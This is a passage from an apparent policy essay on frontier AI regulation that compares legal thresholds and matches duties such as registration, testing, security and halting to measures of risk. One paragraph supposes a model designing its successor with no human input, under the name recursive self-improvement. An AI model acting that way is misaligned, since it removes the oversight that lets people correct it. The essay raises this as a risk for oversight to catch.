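| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations *and* $500 million in revenue | Economic, with compute as a stand-in for capability |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP *or* designation | Mixed |
| FRONTIER Act | Advanced models, with duties that vary by developer size | Mixed |
| Anthropic's draft (blocking power) | Imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | Capability-based |
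| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | Capability-based |

### Matching measures to duties

No measure is best for every duty. An early, crude measure is enough to justify requiring a developer to register, but stopping its work requires much better evidence. The table matches each duty with the measure that seems most sensible to me.

| Duty | What should start it | Main reason |
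|---|---|---|
| Registration | High training compute or research spending, whichever comes first | Developers know both early, and a false alarm costs only a form |
| Disclosure | The same, with lighter paperwork for developers that have few resources | The public needs information from labs without sales too |
| Testing | Registration, with repeat tests after a jump in general capability | Developers can't avoid the duty by not looking |
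| Security | A dangerous capability that the developer can't rule out or expects a training run to produce | A thief can steal a model as soon as it exists |
| Release limits | Dangerous-capability tests, together with tests of the safeguards | The risk depends on what users can actually get the model to do |
| Halting | Strong evidence of danger and no adequate safeguards, with prompt independent review | Mistakes are very costly in both directions |

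Security is the difficult case because the best evidence comes from a full evaluation of the finished model, but the developer has to protect the model while it is still training. Compute plans, pretraining loss and tests of partly trained versions can give a rough forecast of its capabilities. If the forecast is too high, the developer will have given a harmless model more protection than it needed for a few months.

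For release limits, how a model is released matters as much as its score, because a company can add filters to a model on its own servers but not to copies people have downloaded.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another US proposal, would turn this kind of matching into a public scale. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. The proposal models this scale on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. This would be a big improvement on letting each company write its own levels, although six months is a short time to settle questions experts still disagree on.

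The timing of a trigger matters most when it calls for a halt. California's November proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, but much of the danger may already be present by the time a model designs its successor with no human input. An acceleration in AI research could prompt closer oversight before then. Shared limits on perplexity might add another early warning, but such a general score seems too vague to justify a halt on its own.

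In this scheme, regulators can use revenue to help decide who pays for oversight and which small firms get simpler forms, but they should not use it to decide whether a developer must test a dangerous model or protect it from theft.

### The case against mixed systems

A system that combines several measures is harder to understand and run than a single numerical threshold. Each measure needs a definition, someone to collect the data and a way to settle disputes. A lab planning a training run can calculate how much compute it will use, but it can't know in advance how the model will perform on tests or whether a regulator will designate it for oversight. That uncertainty may discourage investment, especially by startups without large legal teams.

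A filter reduces uncertainty because a developer can tell from its compute or spending plans that the law will cover it, though not how strict its later duties will be. The most complicated rules would also fall on the few companies at the frontier, which can afford lawyers.

A more serious objection is that a regulator weighing several criteria has the discretion to favor one company or punish another and still find a criterion that justifies the decision. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how hard it is to judge such a decision when the government publishes no standard. Even written criteria can be vague. *Beyond Training* cites the critic Carey, who argues that the EU's reliance on "systemic risk" builds uncertainty into the law and leaves private companies to define the most important risks.

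Removing regulators' discretion makes the rules harder to strengthen. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. That is a worse risk than giving regulators some discretion, because measures of AI go out of date within months.

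The EU's approach suggests how to limit that judgment. The Act lists the criteria and lets a developer contest its classification and, if designated, ask for a new assessment after six months. Legislators could add a deadline for each decision and require the regulator to publish its reasons, without details that would help an attacker.

The remaining danger is political. Joining a mixed bill's conditions with "and" is the easiest way to win over its opponents, since every extra condition exempts someone. Legislators added SB 53's revenue condition while they were trying to spare startups and answer critics. A developer can avoid such a rule by staying below whichever threshold is easiest for it, whereas it would have to stay below all of them if the conditions were joined with "or".
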